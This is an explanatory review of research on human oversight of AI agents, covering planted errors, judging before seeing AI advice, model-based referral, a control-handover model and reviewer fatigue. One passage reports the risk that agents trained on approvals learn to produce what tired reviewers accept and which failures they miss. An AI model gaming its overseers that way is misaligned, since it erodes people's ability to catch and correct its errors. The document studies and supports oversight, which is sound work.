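The experimental evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms, as the calculation would predict.

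Airports spread out their planted targets instead of showing them in bursts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on this method. The first tests the method itself, and the later ones examine whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the planted ones and whether it depends on feedback. Both questions matter for AI review, because AI may make kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

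*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen everything. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader doubles the work. Planting cases could still be better than using a single reader without them.

Planted images don't stop people from tiring. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport checkpoint screeners whose hit rate on planted images began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. The EU lets screeners work for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

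The least disputed use of planted errors is to measure how many errors people miss, which can't be learned from ordinary records, but even this takes many planted errors. A bookkeeper who catches 10 of 20 could have a true hit rate from about 27% to 73%, and catching 50 of 100 would narrow that range to about 40% to 60%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining a lot of data for each screener and using a large, representative library of threats.

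Anthropic's test of permission requests shows that a company can safely plant errors in an AI agent's work, since the dangerous commands never ran. But each tester saw only one planted error, so the test can't show whether such errors make people more alert afterwards. The experiment on silent defects gives some indirect support for that idea, because programmers fixed more defects after seeing the results of their earlier work.

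The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some threat images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Likewise, a bookkeeper who sees only crude forgeries could become good at spotting them and feel safe about everything else.

### Writing down an answer first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. They reported that these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least.

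Later experiments, including the one with trainee teachers, mostly show that judging before seeing the AI's answer protects people against bad advice. It doesn't reliably improve overall accuracy, and Agudo's participants lost much of their advantage once they saw the AI's answer.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the first judgement also leaves a record for later analysis, even if the person abandons it.

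With an AI agent, judging first can mean doing the whole job, which removes the reason for having the agent. It would take less work to write down a few conditions that a correct result must meet. Before opening the agent's proposal, the bookkeeper could note which supplier is due a payment, roughly how much, and the account number in the contract. The experiments on judging first used short cases with a single answer, so they give only indirect support for this approach.

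### A better screen for the tutors

Faas and colleagues tried to improve asynchronous oversight by changing the interface. Their eight tutors had found reviewing the learning assistant's chats repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference. In the ninth week, the researchers added five features and revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. The tutors used the new version for about three weeks.

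The eight reviewers most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also save conversations for later, receive comments on their feedback, and send messages to students. Seven rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the eighth rated it the same. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. Only one rated the work as more social than before, and the others rated it the same or lower.

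The study measured the quality of the work, not how many errors the tutors found. Better work might keep people attentive, but some of the changes could hide errors. Tutors used the filter to pick the most stimulating conversations, so a dull conversation with a serious mistake in it could go unread. An employer who offers such a filter should choose at least some of the cases at random.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised they had criticised something in one chat and then taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show where reviewers disagree but can't settle what the assistant should do. Nobody can calculate a hit rate until that is settled.

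### Letting a machine choose what people see

A company could have a second AI model check every payment and send only the doubtful ones to the bookkeeper. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar approach, learning to defer, in which a system assigns each case to a machine or a person.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are bad, and the model flags 80 of these and 5% of the good ones. The bookkeeper then receives only the 575 flagged payments, about one in seven of which is bad, compared with one in 100 before. The bookkeeper has 94% less to read and should be quicker to suspect an error. But the other 20 bad payments never reach the bookkeeper, who can therefore catch at most 80.

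Let s be the share of errors that the model flags, h₁ the reviewer's hit rate when reading everything, and h₂ the hit rate on flagged cases. Referral catches more errors than reading everything if

s × h₂ > h₁

In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search experiment, people found about 70% of rare targets and 93% of common ones. At those rates, referral would catch more errors than having a person check everything only if the model flagged more than 75% of the errors. In practice, someone who has to read 10,000 payments may find far fewer than 70% of the errors, which would lower that threshold.

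The loss also depends on whether the person would have caught what the model misses. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so taking them out of those decisions would have allowed only six more. A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers might notice far more of a model's mistakes.

The Swedish breast screening trial was more cautious, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its good results support moving people's attention towards risky cases, but they don't show that it is safe to leave the other cases unread.

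An employer can look for the model's misses by having someone check a random sample of the payments it passes, but the sample has to be large. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 payments the model passes are bad, so a sample of 300 has only a 48% chance of including one or more of them. It may be easier to plant known errors before the model checks the payments and count how many it flags.

### When a person should take back control

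An overseer can also choose when to take over, rather than which cases to review. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this choice mathematically in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* They assume that an agent's errors come in clusters, because the agent builds on its own mistakes. A coding agent that misreads a failing test, for example, may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result.

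In a simplified version with one kind of error, the rate at which errors occur at time t is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ φ(t − tₖ)

Here μ is the rate of errors not caused by earlier ones. The sum covers all earlier errors, at times tₖ, and φ describes how much each one raises the risk, an effect that fades with time. The person's checking effort, e, runs from 0 to 1. Checking stops errors from causing more errors, but in this model it doesn't prevent the first one.

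If each error directly causes n more on average when nobody checks, the long-run error rate is μ / [1 − n(1 − e)]. Say the agent makes one error an hour that has no earlier cause, each error costs £100, and moderate checking (e = 0.5) costs £150 an hour:

| Further errors caused by each error (n) | Errors per hour without checking | Errors per hour with checking | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
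| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | £67 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.67 | £333 |

The agent makes new errors equally often in both cases, but checking is a waste of money in the first and well worth it in the second.

The full model also includes penalties for using the person's time, for each handover and for unstable results. Yan and colleagues used machine learning to find a good policy in a simulation. When the AI started in control, the policy gave the person control 46.4% of the time. This share fell to 0.9% when each error raised the risk of further errors half as much, and rose to 73.6% when each error raised it one and a half times as much. It also fell steeply when the penalty for using the person's time increased.

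In a simulation, the policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. But checking was assumed to work in the simulation, so the result doesn't show that real overseers would do as well.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues examined 163 sessions with coding agents and 950 test runs on other tasks. In both datasets, knowing when earlier errors had happened improved predictions of later ones. This doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard stretch of work could produce several, but a recent error would be a useful warning in either case.

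The model also assumes that the person learns of each error promptly, so it can guide what they do after detecting an error but does not help them detect it. An overseer who misses the first three errors in a cluster will think the agent is making few errors and may hand it more work. Yan and colleagues recognise that delays in detection could let errors build up, and say this may make continuous supervision more valuable.

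### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

The remedies so far treat the overseer's abilities as more or less fixed, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes them. They sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on AI get less practice looking for evidence and questioning what they read, so they become worse at judging the AI's work. They also tire of approval requests and begin to accept them quickly.

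Training could make this problem worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, because agents may then learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents might even learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but don't measure it.

The slogan is too strong as a general rule, because the programmers who reviewed code with silent defects got better at it within one session. People can apparently build skill by overseeing if they get feedback, though overseeing without it may well erode their skill.

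Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty countermeasures. The evidence for them varies widely:

| Proposal | Evidence on detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement before seeing the AI's | Several experiments found better resistance to wrong advice |
| Plant known errors | Mixed results from image searches |
| Do the task regularly without AI | Brief manual work helped in flight simulations, with no test over months |
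| Have a machine check first | The classifier in Anthropic's test blocked 89% of dangerous commands |
| Teach people to read AI output critically | Skitka and colleagues' training reduced only errors of following bad advice |
| Enforce breaks | Indirect: CASRA reports that breaks improve performance in various attention tasks |
| Review related actions together | Indirect: fewer, well-placed checks saved time in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which didn't count errors caught |
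| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | None yet, as Mitchell and colleagues introduce the idea |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as its user tires | None yet, for the same reason |

Some of these measures, including breaks, planted errors and later audits, have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice their own fatigue. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their own numbers. For example, a bookkeeper whose employer tracks review time could leave each payment open for a minute without reading it.

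Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people's skills decline. They base that claim partly on people's own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing.

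They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they argue that people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that explanations can inspire unwarranted trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support the point about trust, since people with a clearer record of the agent's work were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

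The third objection is that overseers will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that developers often train AI systems on the preferences of the same users whose judgement may be declining. Their reply doesn't rule out a more modest objection, that better AI systems could let fewer errors through even if their overseers get worse, as with Endsley's conundrum.
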